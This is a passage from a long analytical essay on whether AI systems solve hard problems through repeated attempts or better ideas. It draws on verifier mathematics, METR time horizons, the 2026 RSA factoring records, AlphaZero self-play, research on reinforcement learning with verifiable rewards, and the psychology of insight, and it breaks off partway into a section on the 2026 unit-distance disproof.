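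Improving each attempt helps most on these hard problems. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives a formula for the benefit. When a system makes ten attempts, a small increase in the chance that each one succeeds raises the chance of at least one success by about ten times as much if the chance per attempt was near zero, and by almost nothing if it was already 90 per cent. The study tested a method meant to make a model's attempts differ more from one another. On a set of school mathematics problems, the method solved 54 per cent of the 61 problems that the ordinary method had never solved, but it added nothing on those that the ordinary method already solved more than 35 per cent of the time.

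Repeated attempts may be statistically independent and still start from the same few ideas, like the favourite ideas that mathematicians saw o3-mini-high run through. If none of those ideas works, later attempts are no more likely to succeed than the first.

### Why persistence needs a verifier

More attempts produce more right answers and more wrong ones. If a system makes 100 attempts, each with a 2 per cent chance of being right, it will have on average two right answers and 98 wrong ones. If it picks one at random, its chance of being right is still 2 per cent. The extra attempts help only if there is a way to tell which answers are right.

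A common substitute for a verifier is a vote, in which the system returns the answer it produced most often. This works when the right answer is the most common one, but in that case a single attempt would probably have been right too. Voting tends to discard right answers that come up rarely.

*ScaleDiag* (2026) shows how much of the gain from extra tries can be lost without a perfect checker. The researchers gave four models a picture of a computer screen and an instruction, and each model had to say where to click. With eight tries and a perfect checker, accuracy was 5.1 to 11.0 points higher than with a single best guess. When the researchers instead chose the click closest to all the others, accuracy changed by −1.4 to +0.3 points. When the extra tries included the right spot, often only one or two of the eight had found it. *Large Language Monkeys* had found something similar on mathematics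 problems. Voting stopped improving after a few hundred attempts, while the share of problems with at least one right answer continued to grow.

An imperfect verifier can be nearly as bad as none. Suppose that a checker passes every right answer but also lets through a share *f* of the wrong ones. The share of right answers among those that pass is then

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

If *p* and *f* are both 1 per cent, about half of the accepted answers are wrong. If a harder problem lowers *p* to 0.01 per cent, the same verifier accepts about 100 wrong answers for every right one. Harder problems therefore need stricter verifiers, which is one reason mathematics, where Lean can check proofs, suits persistent systems so well.

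The history of astronomy has examples of repeated attempts with both strong and weak verification. In *Terence Tao*, a podcast interview from March 2026, Dwarkesh Patel compares Johannes Kepler to a language model set to produce unusual outputs. Kepler spent about twenty years trying out relationships between the planets' orbits, including musical harmonies and nested geometric solids, and eventually found three that held. Tao answers that these trials needed an equal amount of verification. Tycho Brahe's observations provided it, because they were ten times more precise than earlier ones and ruled out the nested solids. Johann Bode later fitted a formula to the distances of six planets, which were too few to verify it. The formula went on to match Uranus and the asteroid Ceres, but astronomers then found Neptune far from where the formula put it.

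Tao thinks AI has made ideas almost effortless to produce, and that there is now too little capacity to check them. No peer reviewer can read a thousand theories a day, and journals already report receiving many AI-written submissions.

Success in at least one attempt is also weak evidence of reliability. *CARM* (2026) contrasts best-of-*k*, which measures whether at least one of *k* answers is right, with worst-of-*k*, which measures whether all of them are. A system that is right 90 per cent of the time will almost certainly be right at least once in ten attempts, but all ten times only 35 per cent of the time. A mathematician who needs one proof cares about the first number, but a hospital that can't take back a wrong dose cares about the second, which persistence doesn't improve.

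### How a long run builds on itself

Agents that work for days depend on the notes they save. A coding agent may also keep a plan in a file and mark the parts it has finished. When its context window fills up, the system starts a new one containing the plan, a summary and the latest results. Accurate notes stop the agent from repeating an approach that has already failed.

The agent needs saved states to backtrack. It saves a copy of the program when all the tests pass, tries a risky change, and returns to the copy if the change makes things worse. Someone proving a theorem in Lean can do the same with a half-finished proof, keeping the steps Lean has accepted and replacing the next one.

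Agents can also divide a large job. One agent splits it into parts and gives each part to another agent with its own context window. These agents work in parallel and send back their results, which the first agent combines. This saves time, but two agents may choose definitions that don't match, and a short summary may omit a condition that the next step depends on. A hundred agents can also each work on the same undivided problem, which amounts to a hundred independent attempts. So you can't tell from the number of agents which kind of persistence a system used.

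Keeping partial results can greatly reduce the work a system needs to do. Suppose a proof has ten steps and the system gets each one right half of the time. It gets all ten right in a single attempt once in 1,024 tries on average. If a verifier can check each step separately, the system can keep every step that passes and repeat only the one that failed. It then needs an average of two tries per step, or 20 in all. In general, with *m* steps and a chance *q* of getting each one right, the average falls from (1/*q*)<sup>*m*</sup> attempts at the whole proof to *m*/*q* attempts at single steps.

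Lean can check each intermediate result separately, but it can only confirm that the result is true, not that it helps prove the final theorem. A system that proves hundreds of true but useless lemmas has made no progress. Without some judgement about which steps are promising, the search grows as fast as before.

Unnoticed errors also add up. If each of 100 steps has a 1 per cent chance of a hidden mistake, only 37 per cent of runs contain none. This reverses the calculation at the beginning of this section, where one success in 100 independent attempts was enough, because one mistake in a chain of 100 steps can ruin the whole run. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* reports experiments consistent with this, in which agents did worse as chains of dependent decisions grew longer.

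### Tao's jumping machines

In the same interview, Tao compares open mathematical problems to a mountain range in the dark. Some walls are three, six or fifteen feet high and some cliffs are a mile high, but nobody knows in advance which is which. Human mathematicians climb by finding a handhold, marking it, and helping others up to it. Tao likens AI tools to machines that can jump two metres, higher than any person can. They reach the tops of some low walls that people had missed, but otherwise they land back where they started.

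Tao bases this on the Erdős problems. By March 2026, mathematicians had solved about 50 of the roughly 1,100 with the help of AI. Almost all of the solved problems had hardly any literature, and the typical solution combined one obscure technique with a known result. After a busy month, AI had stopped solving problems on its own. Tao knew of three attempts to run leading models on every problem in the list, which had produced only minor observations and some solutions already in the literature. In systematic studies, a tool solved any given problem perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of the time, but Tao said the companies "can buy scale", and then "you just pick the winners".

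The failed sweeps look more like the mixed set in the table, where a few problems have a fair chance of being solved and most have almost none, than like a set where every problem has this rate as its *p* in the formula. If every problem did, a hundred attempts at each would solve most of the list. In a mixed set, more attempts by the same models would have added little, and a better model would have helped much more. Tao expected this, and said that the next big advance in models might solve a few more problems.

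Patel draws a more optimistic conclusion from the same facts. Once AI can solve problems of a certain difficulty, it can try every problem of that difficulty at once, whereas nobody can make a million copies of a human mathematician. Tao agrees that AI excels at breadth and human experts at depth, and thinks mathematicians should pose large classes of problems to make use of that breadth. A third use for many attempts is therefore to spread them over many problems instead of using them all on one.

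In Tao's view, the tools lacked the cumulative process of two people at a blackboard, who try an idea, see it fail, change it, and gradually map out what works. The tools could imitate this a little, but mostly they relied on repetition. Each new session also started without anything learned in the last one, and the work might at best become a tiny part of the next model's training data.

Later systems fit the picture less well in software, where agents now finish long jobs that involve repeated testing and repair. Saved notes also partly make up for forgetting, though they preserve results rather than skill, because the model's internal numbers stay the same. In mathematics, the problems solved in the autumn of 2026 were far harder than the picture's two-metre walls, but difficulty alone doesn't show whether a system built up its solution step by step. The 10,000 or so agents behind OpenAI's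 Navier–Stokes proof may have built on one another's partial results, or they may have made separate attempts from different starting points.

### Who gains more from extra hours

In *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024), METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, compared human experts and AI agents at different time limits on seven open-ended tasks in machine-learning research, such as making a program run faster. When each side had two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the humans. With eight hours the humans were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent.

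The agents were fast and knew a lot, so they did well at the start. The humans learned from their first hours and made better use of the later ones. So in late 2024, people were better than AI at persisting on long tasks, even though AI could make far more attempts.

Those agents are two years old, and METR has since mostly reported a different measure, the time horizon. Its name makes it easy to mistake for a measure of persistence.

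### What time horizons measure

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the measure in terms of human time. METR first has experts do each task and takes an average of the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve to its success rate. If *t* is the time a human needs, the curve has the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

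where β is a positive number that describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the agent succeeds half of the time, so *h* is its 50 per cent time horizon. The 80 per cent horizon is always shorter. If β is 1, it is a quarter of *h*.

The eight hours in an eight-hour horizon is how long the task would take a person, not how long the agent works. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions and can often write a program in one go. In Tao's terms, they sometimes jump a wall that a person has to climb.

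The tasks demand some continuity. METR excludes jobs that split into separate pieces, so a thousand one-hour problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system where each repair reveals a new problem. To finish such a task by luck in one independent attempt, an agent would have to write the whole thing correctly the first time.

The six runs also show that difficulty varies widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent based on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would help most with the mixed third. They may also help with some of the tasks it always failed, since an agent with a 10 per cent chance of success on each attempt fails six times in a row more often than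 not.

The comparison between people and models isn't based on equal effort. According to a review at emptysqua.re, METR's human testers ran out of time after eight hours, while the models in the original study had no time limit and a generous token limit. The people were also new to each task, and METR compares them to a new employee or freelance contractor, who would take longer than someone who already knew the project.

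Horizons have grown very quickly. The same review gives two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 and 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, a doubling about every seven months. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, less than three months after its predecessor reached about five. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had expected 24 hours by the end of the year and now thought that far too conservative. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test suite had too few tasks that were hard enough. By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

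METR published a new version with longer tasks on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

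The new version also includes tasks without an automatic verifier, and the models did much worse on those. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Training may partly explain these results, since developers can most easily reward work that a program can check. The results also fit what happens to repeated attempts without a verifier, because a model that can't recognise a good test design gains little from producing a hundred designs.

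Outside researchers have also examined the measure. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 systems and found that tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in the human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in those times as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

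A harsher critique, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), compares the horizons with results OpenAI and Google reported for AI's work inside their own companies. At 80 per cent reliability, the METR-style horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the METR-style figures from a general index of capability, so they are not METR's own measurements, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. These problems probably don't explain the whole gap, which suggests that the week-long tasks have clearer instructions and a more reliable final test than ordinary work does. Persistence is useful under those conditions.

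### The RSA records of September 2026

Two code-breaking records show what persistence can do when those conditions are perfect. RSA, a widely used form of encryption, relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is very hard. The company behind RSA once published a list of such products as a challenge. The factoring record stood at 829 bits (250 digits) from February 2020 until September 2026, when it was broken twice in 16 days.

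*RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September with the company's Devin agent. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) then gave the two factors of an 896-bit number, found with Claude on 19 September. Anyone can verify the result by multiplying them.

The method was an old one, the general number field sieve. It builds on a trick that works by hand for small numbers. For example, 8,051 equals 90² − 7², which is (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97. For large numbers, nobody can find suitable squares directly, so the sieve tests a huge number of candidates for a special property, keeps those that have it, and combines them to produce the squares. The problem is especially well suited to persistence because each test is quick and independent of the others, and the successes add up.

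Claude adapted existing software for this method to run on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also run AI models. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which works out to an average of about 1,100 GPUs running at once. *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of Weis's account, says that Claude also managed the computation, running it as low-priority jobs on up to 2,048 GPUs whenever Anthropic's regular work left them idle. The summary suggests that Claude supplied tedious connecting work rather than clever design. *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (Newsroom America, 2026) likewise says that the effort involved coordinating computing capacity and yielded no new algorithm.

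Claude showed persistence in adapting the software, not in the factoring itself. The GPUs did the factoring, and they would have done it just as well with software that a person had adapted. The programming job was long and fiddly, and nobody had finished it in more than six years, perhaps because few people thought it worth their time. Claude still out-persisted people by finishing it. Weis concluded that many organisations with large GPU fleets could now break 1,024-bit keys, which some old devices may still use.

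The standard today is 2,048 bits. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks such records, estimates that a 2,048-bit key is about 35 billion times harder to factor with the same method than the September record. The record took 30 GPU-years, so a 2,048-bit key would take about a trillion. No plausible number of idle machines would be enough, so an attacker would need either a much better method or a large quantum computer.

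## What a better idea is, and whether search can produce one

A solver outsmarts a rival when it has the same knowledge but needs fewer attempts. This definition leaves open where the good attempts come from, which psychologists have argued about for roughly a century. Some explain a good idea as a change in how the solver sees the problem, and others as the recognition of something familiar. AI programs help with this argument because engineers can count a program's attempts and inspect its training, which nobody can do with a person.

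### Insight as a change of representation

The Gestalt psychologists, working in Germany in the early twentieth century, thought people often fail at a problem because they have represented it badly. More effort with the same representation doesn't help, but once a stuck solver drops an assumption or groups the parts differently, the solution may follow within seconds.

A chessboard puzzle shows how much this can change. Someone cuts off two diagonally opposite corners, which leaves 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes cover them, if each domino covers two neighbouring squares? Most people start placing dominoes, which can take a very long time, since even the intact board has nearly 13 million coverings. But opposite corners have the same colour, so the cut board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so the answer is no. A computer could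 reach the same answer by trying every arrangement on this board, but that would take far too long on a much larger one, where the colour argument would still take one line.

In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) suggest that this suddenness may distinguish people from other animals. Other animals also make tools, but apparently only through gradual trial and error, while human invention often comes with a "sudden realization". Their examples are penicillin and the ring structure of benzene.

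The contrast is weaker than it looks. Wolfgang Köhler, a founder of the Gestalt school, based much of his case for insight on chimpanzees that paused and then stacked boxes to reach fruit. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin by noticing that mould had killed the bacteria on a dish, which seems closer to recognising something important than to restructuring a problem.

### Simon's account of intuition as recognition

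Herbert Simon thought that recognition explained most of what people call intuition. In 1973 William Chase and Simon showed chess players positions for five seconds and asked them to rebuild each one from memory. With positions from real games, a master replaced about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about four. When the pieces stood at random, the master did hardly better than the beginner. The master's advantage therefore came from having learned perhaps 50,000 groups of pieces, rather than from a better general memory. Each familiar group also brought suitable moves to mind.

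Simon later wrote that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". People develop this recognition through years of practice, but the good move seems to come from nowhere because recognition is quick and they can't watch themselves do it.

This explains routine expertise better than it explains new ideas. Someone who sees the cut chessboard puzzle for the first time has no stored pattern for it, but they may have a more general one, such as looking for a quantity that no move changes. A mathematician who has used that trick many times would probably solve the puzzle in a minute, and an onlooker who didn't know the trick would call this a flash of insight.

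Simon also thought that people could search for a new representation, much as they search for a move. With Craig Kaplan, he found that people solved the chessboard puzzle sooner when the squares were labeled "bread" and "butter" than when they were blank. The labels made the pairing easier to notice. If Simon is right, insight can also result from search, through descriptions of the problem rather than arrangements of dominoes.

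Both accounts imply that a solver with a good idea has less searching left to do. In their 1976 lecture on AI, Newell and Simon treated this reduction in search as the mark of intelligence.

### Why effort can't replace judgement

Suppose a proof has ten steps and the solver has 20 options at each. That gives 20<sup>10</sup>, or about 10 trillion, possible paths. A computer that tries a million paths a second would need nearly four months to try them all. If the solver has enough judgement to narrow each step to three options, only 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, paths remain, and the same computer finishes in less than a tenth of a second.

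More computing power makes little difference without this judgement. With 20 options per step, a thousand times as many attempts let the solver find proofs about two steps longer. With three options per step, the same increase adds about six steps.

Narrowing the options is also risky, because the solver may discard the right one. If its three favourites at each step include the right one 90 per cent of the time, all ten right steps survive in only 35 per cent of cases. In the other cases, no amount of searching the short list will find the proof. If a list of five includes the right step 99 per cent of the time, the proof stays within reach in 90 per cent of cases, but the solver has nearly 10 million paths to search. The solver therefore needs judgement good enough for a short list to include the right step reliably.

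### Positions per second in chess

Chess programs give a rough measure of how far judgement can replace search. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on hundreds of custom chips and on rules people wrote for judging positions. Twenty years later, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to judge positions itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) compares AlphaZero's speed with Stockfish's, the leading conventional program of the time.

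| Program | Chess positions examined per second |
|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | about 200 million |
| Stockfish, 2017 | 70 million |
| AlphaZero, 2017 | 80,000 |

Stockfish examined 875 positions for each one AlphaZero examined. AlphaZero still won 28 of their 100 games and drew the rest.

However, counting positions understates how much computation AlphaZero did. It ran a large neural network on every position, which took far more arithmetic than the hand-written formula Stockfish used then, and it had special chips to do this quickly. AlphaZero may well have done more computation than Stockfish in total. Whether a solver made fewer attempts than its rival can therefore depend on what counts as an attempt. Some chess experts also complained that the match settings put Stockfish at a disadvantage. Stockfish's developers have since added a small neural network, so it now combines fast search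 with learned judgement.

*Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, recounts that nobody found rules that judged Go positions well, so programs had to learn this from records of human games or from playing against themselves. AlphaZero then used the same design for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, so its strength is unlikely to have come from chess knowledge its makers had built in.

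### How self-play turns search into judgement

AlphaZero's judgement itself came from search, using a method from AlphaGo Zero, its predecessor in Go. Given a position, AlphaGo Zero's neural network computes a probability for each possible move, as a first guess, and estimates who will win. The program then explores about 1,600 continuations, mostly trying moves that the network favoured or that have turned out well so far. It counts how often it tries each move, and these counts usually rank the moves better than the first guess did.

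Training then adjusts the network to match the better ranking. Suppose that the first guess gave a move a probability of 10 per cent, but the search spent 1,200 of its 1,600 continuations on it. Training pushes the network towards 75 per cent for that move in that position. It also corrects the estimate of the winner once the game is over. Apart from a small technical term, the error that training reduces is

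$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

where *z* is the actual result of the game, *v* the predicted result, π<sub>a</sub> the share of the search spent on move *a*, and *p*<sub>a</sub> the first guess for that move. The next search starts from better guesses, so the same 1,600 continuations produce a still better ranking, which the network then learns in turn.

DeepMind tested AlphaGo Zero's trained network without search, having it play its first guess at each move. It reached a rating of 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the program that had used search to beat the European Go champion two years earlier. With search, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. (A player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about three games in four.) The network had learned judgement from persistent search in millions of earlier games, and further search still improved its play a great deal.

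Something similar may be happening in programming. In *AI is Now Smarter than Me* (geohot, 2026), the programmer George Hotz writes that he had always imagined building a powerful search for programs that run fast on graphics chips, and that this search turned out to be "just an LLM" (a large language model). This is one programmer's remark, and the model he describes still works through the task at length, so it hasn't replaced search altogether.

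### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Developers train language models in a similar loop, which they call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to a problem, a verifier marks each one right (1) or wrong (0), and training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. In a common version, the size of the adjustment for answer *i* depends on

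$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where *r*<sub>i</sub> is its mark, and *r̄* and σ<sub>r</sub> are the average and the standard deviation of the marks in the group. If two of eight answers are right, each right one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

If all eight answers are wrong, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this happens on exactly the problems the model most needs to learn from. AlphaGo Zero didn't have this difficulty, because every game of Go has a winner.

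The loop clearly improves a model's first answers, but researchers disagree about whether it also enables the model to solve problems that were out of reach before. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started this dispute. It compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning, using pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in *k* attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, one base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

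In one of the training runs by Yue and colleagues, success on the first attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. They concluded that the training had made the model favour solutions it could already produce, and had made some rare ones harder to find. The short list of three options involves the same trade-off, because it speeds up most searches but makes a few fail.

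Some of the catching up could be luck. Answers in AIME, an American school competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right answer on about 64 per cent of the problems. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an answer only if the reasoning behind it was also correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Training made less difference on easier problem sets, and it brought no improvement on Minerva.

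Wen and colleagues used a small language model to judge the reasoning, which is a weakness. Yue and colleagues had checked the reasoning by hand, though on few problems. Their base model answered 25 very hard questions in a set of school mathematics, and it produced at least one sound derivation for 24 of them. They also saw base models catch up in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible. So luck probably explains part of the result on AIME, but not the overall pattern.

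Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found that short training improved a small model in an even less impressive way, mostly by strengthening internal features to do with layout, such as step breaks and the markers around the final answer. Strengthening these features directly in the base model, without training, raised its score from 5 to 19 per cent, about what training had achieved. Many of the base model's answers had already been right, but in a format that the grading program couldn't read. Longer training did add some reasoning, and the share of right answers in any format rose from 30 to 41 per cent.

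The best evidence for new abilities comes from puzzles that the model can't have seen before. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, adapted puzzles from an old computer game to a programming language they had invented. A small model failed all 128 attempts at every puzzle in one family, and ordinary pass-or-fail training didn't help. They then gave the model partial credit for each test its program passed, and later switched back to pass-or-fail. For about 450 more training steps it solved fewer than 1 per cent of the puzzles, and then its success rate jumped to about 100 per cent.

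The base model failed 128 times on each of 100 test puzzles, but those failures don't rule out a success rate of one in 5,000. A solver that improves from that rate to near-certainty has still gained a new ability for any practical purpose. In related tasks about simulating bouncing balls, trained models also handled harder versions and new combinations of familiar tasks. They did worst on tasks that required an unconventional solution, which most resemble the problems psychologists use to study insight.

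### When all the pieces are there

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers tested problems at different distances from what the base model could already do. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on invented arithmetic problems with two to ten operations, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. With more practice on problems of this length, the models found right answers sooner but solved no new problems within 128 attempts. Practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model occasionally solved, did help the models solve new problems, even some with up to 20 operations. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes a similar view as the current consensus.

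Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, separated knowledge of the parts from the ability to combine them. One operation moved the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and the other added three to the first digit. Three small models learned to carry out each operation almost perfectly. Yet on 150 problems that required both, none of them succeeded even once in 64 attempts per problem. Qu then gave them reinforcement learning, either directly or after they had seen 100 worked examples of combinations:

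| Model | Right first time after reinforcement learning, no examples | With 100 examples, before reinforcement learning | With 100 examples, after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% | 6% | 45% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 48% | 55% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 5% | 31% |

Gemma was the exception because it had already solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts at each, which was enough for reinforcement learning to build on. If it solved each of the six only once, it succeeded about once in 20,000 attempts. The other two models had all the knowledge they needed but still made no progress. Qu argues that nobody can say whether reinforcement learning creates abilities without first measuring what the base model can do.

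A few examples from outside can provide that first success. Cai and colleagues had a teacher model write solutions to 20 problems near the limit of what another model could solve, trained that model on them, and then used reinforcement learning. Three rounds of this raised success within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered it by 0.5 points. The new ideas came from the teacher, so this is weak evidence that search alone would have found them.

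Agents can also get new information from their surroundings. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested questions that required two searches, where the agent needed the result of the first to write the second. Within 64 attempts per question, the RL-trained agent answered 81 of 100, the base agent answered 77, and an agent trained to imitate expert solutions to the same training questions answered 73. Zhai and colleagues see this as a real expansion of capability, but the RL-trained agent answered only five questions that the base agent missed, and missed one that the base agent answered. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five.

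Even if Yue and colleagues are right about reach, reinforcement learning gives a model better ideas in the sense used here. A trained model might solve a problem in two attempts when its base model, with nearly the same knowledge, needs 200.

Just by making good steps more frequent, a developer can also produce a model that solves long problems the old one never would in practice, rather than one that only solves the same problems sooner. If nobody can check the steps one by one, a model that gets each step right 20 per cent of the time will complete a ten-step solution about once in 10 million attempts. At 90 per cent per step, it will do so about once in three. The experiments can't show how far this goes in the leading systems, because they used models with at most about 32 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

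### Block's lookup table

All these comparisons are based on a solver's answers. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block argued that right answers can't prove intelligence, however many there are. He imagined a machine with a table of every sensible conversation up to a certain length. Whatever a person types, the machine finds the conversation so far in its table and prints a stored reply. It would pass for an intelligent speaker, although it only looks up replies. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a machine produces its answers as well as on the answers themselves.

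The usual reply is that nobody could build the table. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, calculates that even for conversations of 100 words, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, the table would need 10<sup>400</sup> entries. The observable universe has about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. A real machine that converses well on any subject must therefore do something other than look up whole replies.

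This weakens Block's argument as a reason to doubt an actual system that does well on a wide range of new tasks. It doesn't refute the argument, which was about what intelligence means and so required only that the machine be conceivable. The doubt remains when a system does well only on a narrow range of tasks. A table of answers to a 500-question exam fits on a few sheets of paper, and a model whose training data included the exam may have learned something close to such a table.

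Block's machine also shows why the definition of outsmarting has to mention knowledge. It succeeds on every first attempt only because it had all the answers beforehand, so it out-remembers its rivals rather than outsmarting them.

Choi wants a sharper distinction than this, and insists that the difference between memorising and knowing is "not a matter of degree". On Choi's definition, a system *memorises* if its description grows with the number of answers it can give, and *knows* if its description stays fixed while the number of answers grows without limit. For example, a multiplication table has to grow with every new pair of numbers, but the school method of long multiplication stays the same length however large the numbers get.

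That seems right for multiplication, but it is much harder to apply to an AI system that has just proved one theorem. A single theorem isn't a range of questions that grows without limit, and the proof probably combines steps the system remembered with steps it worked out.

### Reasoning as a kind of search

In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) define reasoning as a search for a chain of intermediate ideas that connects what the solver has to what it wants. They reject the contrast between a system that tries thousands of possibilities and one that thinks. They find the same view of reasoning in the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, who wrote that when the mind can't compare two ideas directly, it has to discover others that link them.

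On their account, this is a search because the results so far determine both the next step and when to stop. A language model can search this way by writing down intermediate steps and reading them back for as long as the problem requires. It can't do so while computing a single token, because that computation always has the same number of stages.

Nwadike and colleagues separate reasoning from memorisation, which reproduces a text almost word for word, and from what they call comprehension, which gets the answer by association without intermediate steps. Which of the three a question calls for can depend on the solver. A model that has seen three school mathematics problems of one type may have to reason about the fourth, but after 10,000 it may answer the next by association.

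A chess master who sees the winning move at once is not reasoning by this definition, though Newell and Simon would rate the performance highest because it needed the least search. The two views are compatible if search is what a solver does and the amount of search it needs measures how well it does it. Either way, a machine's use of search doesn't show that it had no ideas, since people search too, and some of them find the colours on the chessboard that way.

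### A difference of degree

Insight and search are hard to separate sharply, because AlphaGo Zero's judgement grew out of its searches and a chess master's intuition grew out of years of practice. The difference is one of degree, and one can measure it by comparing the success rates per attempt of equally knowledgeable solvers. If one solver succeeds in one attempt out of five and an equally knowledgeable rival in one out of 500, then by this measure the first solver's attempts are a hundred times as good on that problem, wherever its judgement came from.

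The hard part is making the knowledge equal. Pothos and Widdows describe how psychologists approach this in people by distinguishing *crystallised* ability, which depends on what someone has learned, from *fluid* ability, which is tested with unfamiliar tasks where earlier learning helps little. A base model and its trained version have nearly equal knowledge because they share nearly all of their training. The knowledge of a language model and a mathematician differs much more, and almost no task is equally unfamiliar to both.

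The effort behind each attempt also has to be comparable, as AlphaZero's match with Stockfish showed, so tokens or hours may be a fairer measure than the number of attempts. And the comparison has to happen before the idea becomes widely known. The chessboard puzzle is easy once someone has told you to count the colours, because you no longer have to find the idea yourself.

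## What the mathematical proofs of 2026 show

In 2026 AI systems settled a series of famous mathematical problems. Pagel (2026) counted how many problems on Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems were solved each year in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*. From 2015 to 2025 there were about three solutions a year, none involving a language model. In the first eleven months of 2026, 13 solutions were announced, all involving AI.

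The evidence consists of the proofs, a few figures about effort, and experts' opinions about which ideas were new. None of it comes from a controlled comparison, in which an AI system and an equally knowledgeable mathematician would work on the same problem while someone counted their attempts.

### The unit-distance conjecture

On 20 May OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit-distance conjecture, which Erdős proposed in 1946 as a limit on how many pairs among *n* points can lie exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs. If its points have whole-number coordinates, each point away from the edge has 12 others at distance 5: four along its row and column, and eight at offsets such as (3, 4). Shrinking the grid until that distance equals one unit gives about 6*n* pairs. At distance √1105, each point away from the edge has 32 partners. Some larger distances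 give even more partners, but the number of partners grows extremely slowly.

Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. For any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs would grow more slowly than *n*<sup>1+δ</sup>. OpenAI noted in its announcement that mathematicians had long believed square grids were essentially the best choice. The model found infinitely many arrangements with at least *n*<sup>1+δ</sup> pairs for one fixed δ. It replaced the whole-number grid with points from much larger number systems studied in algebraic number theory.

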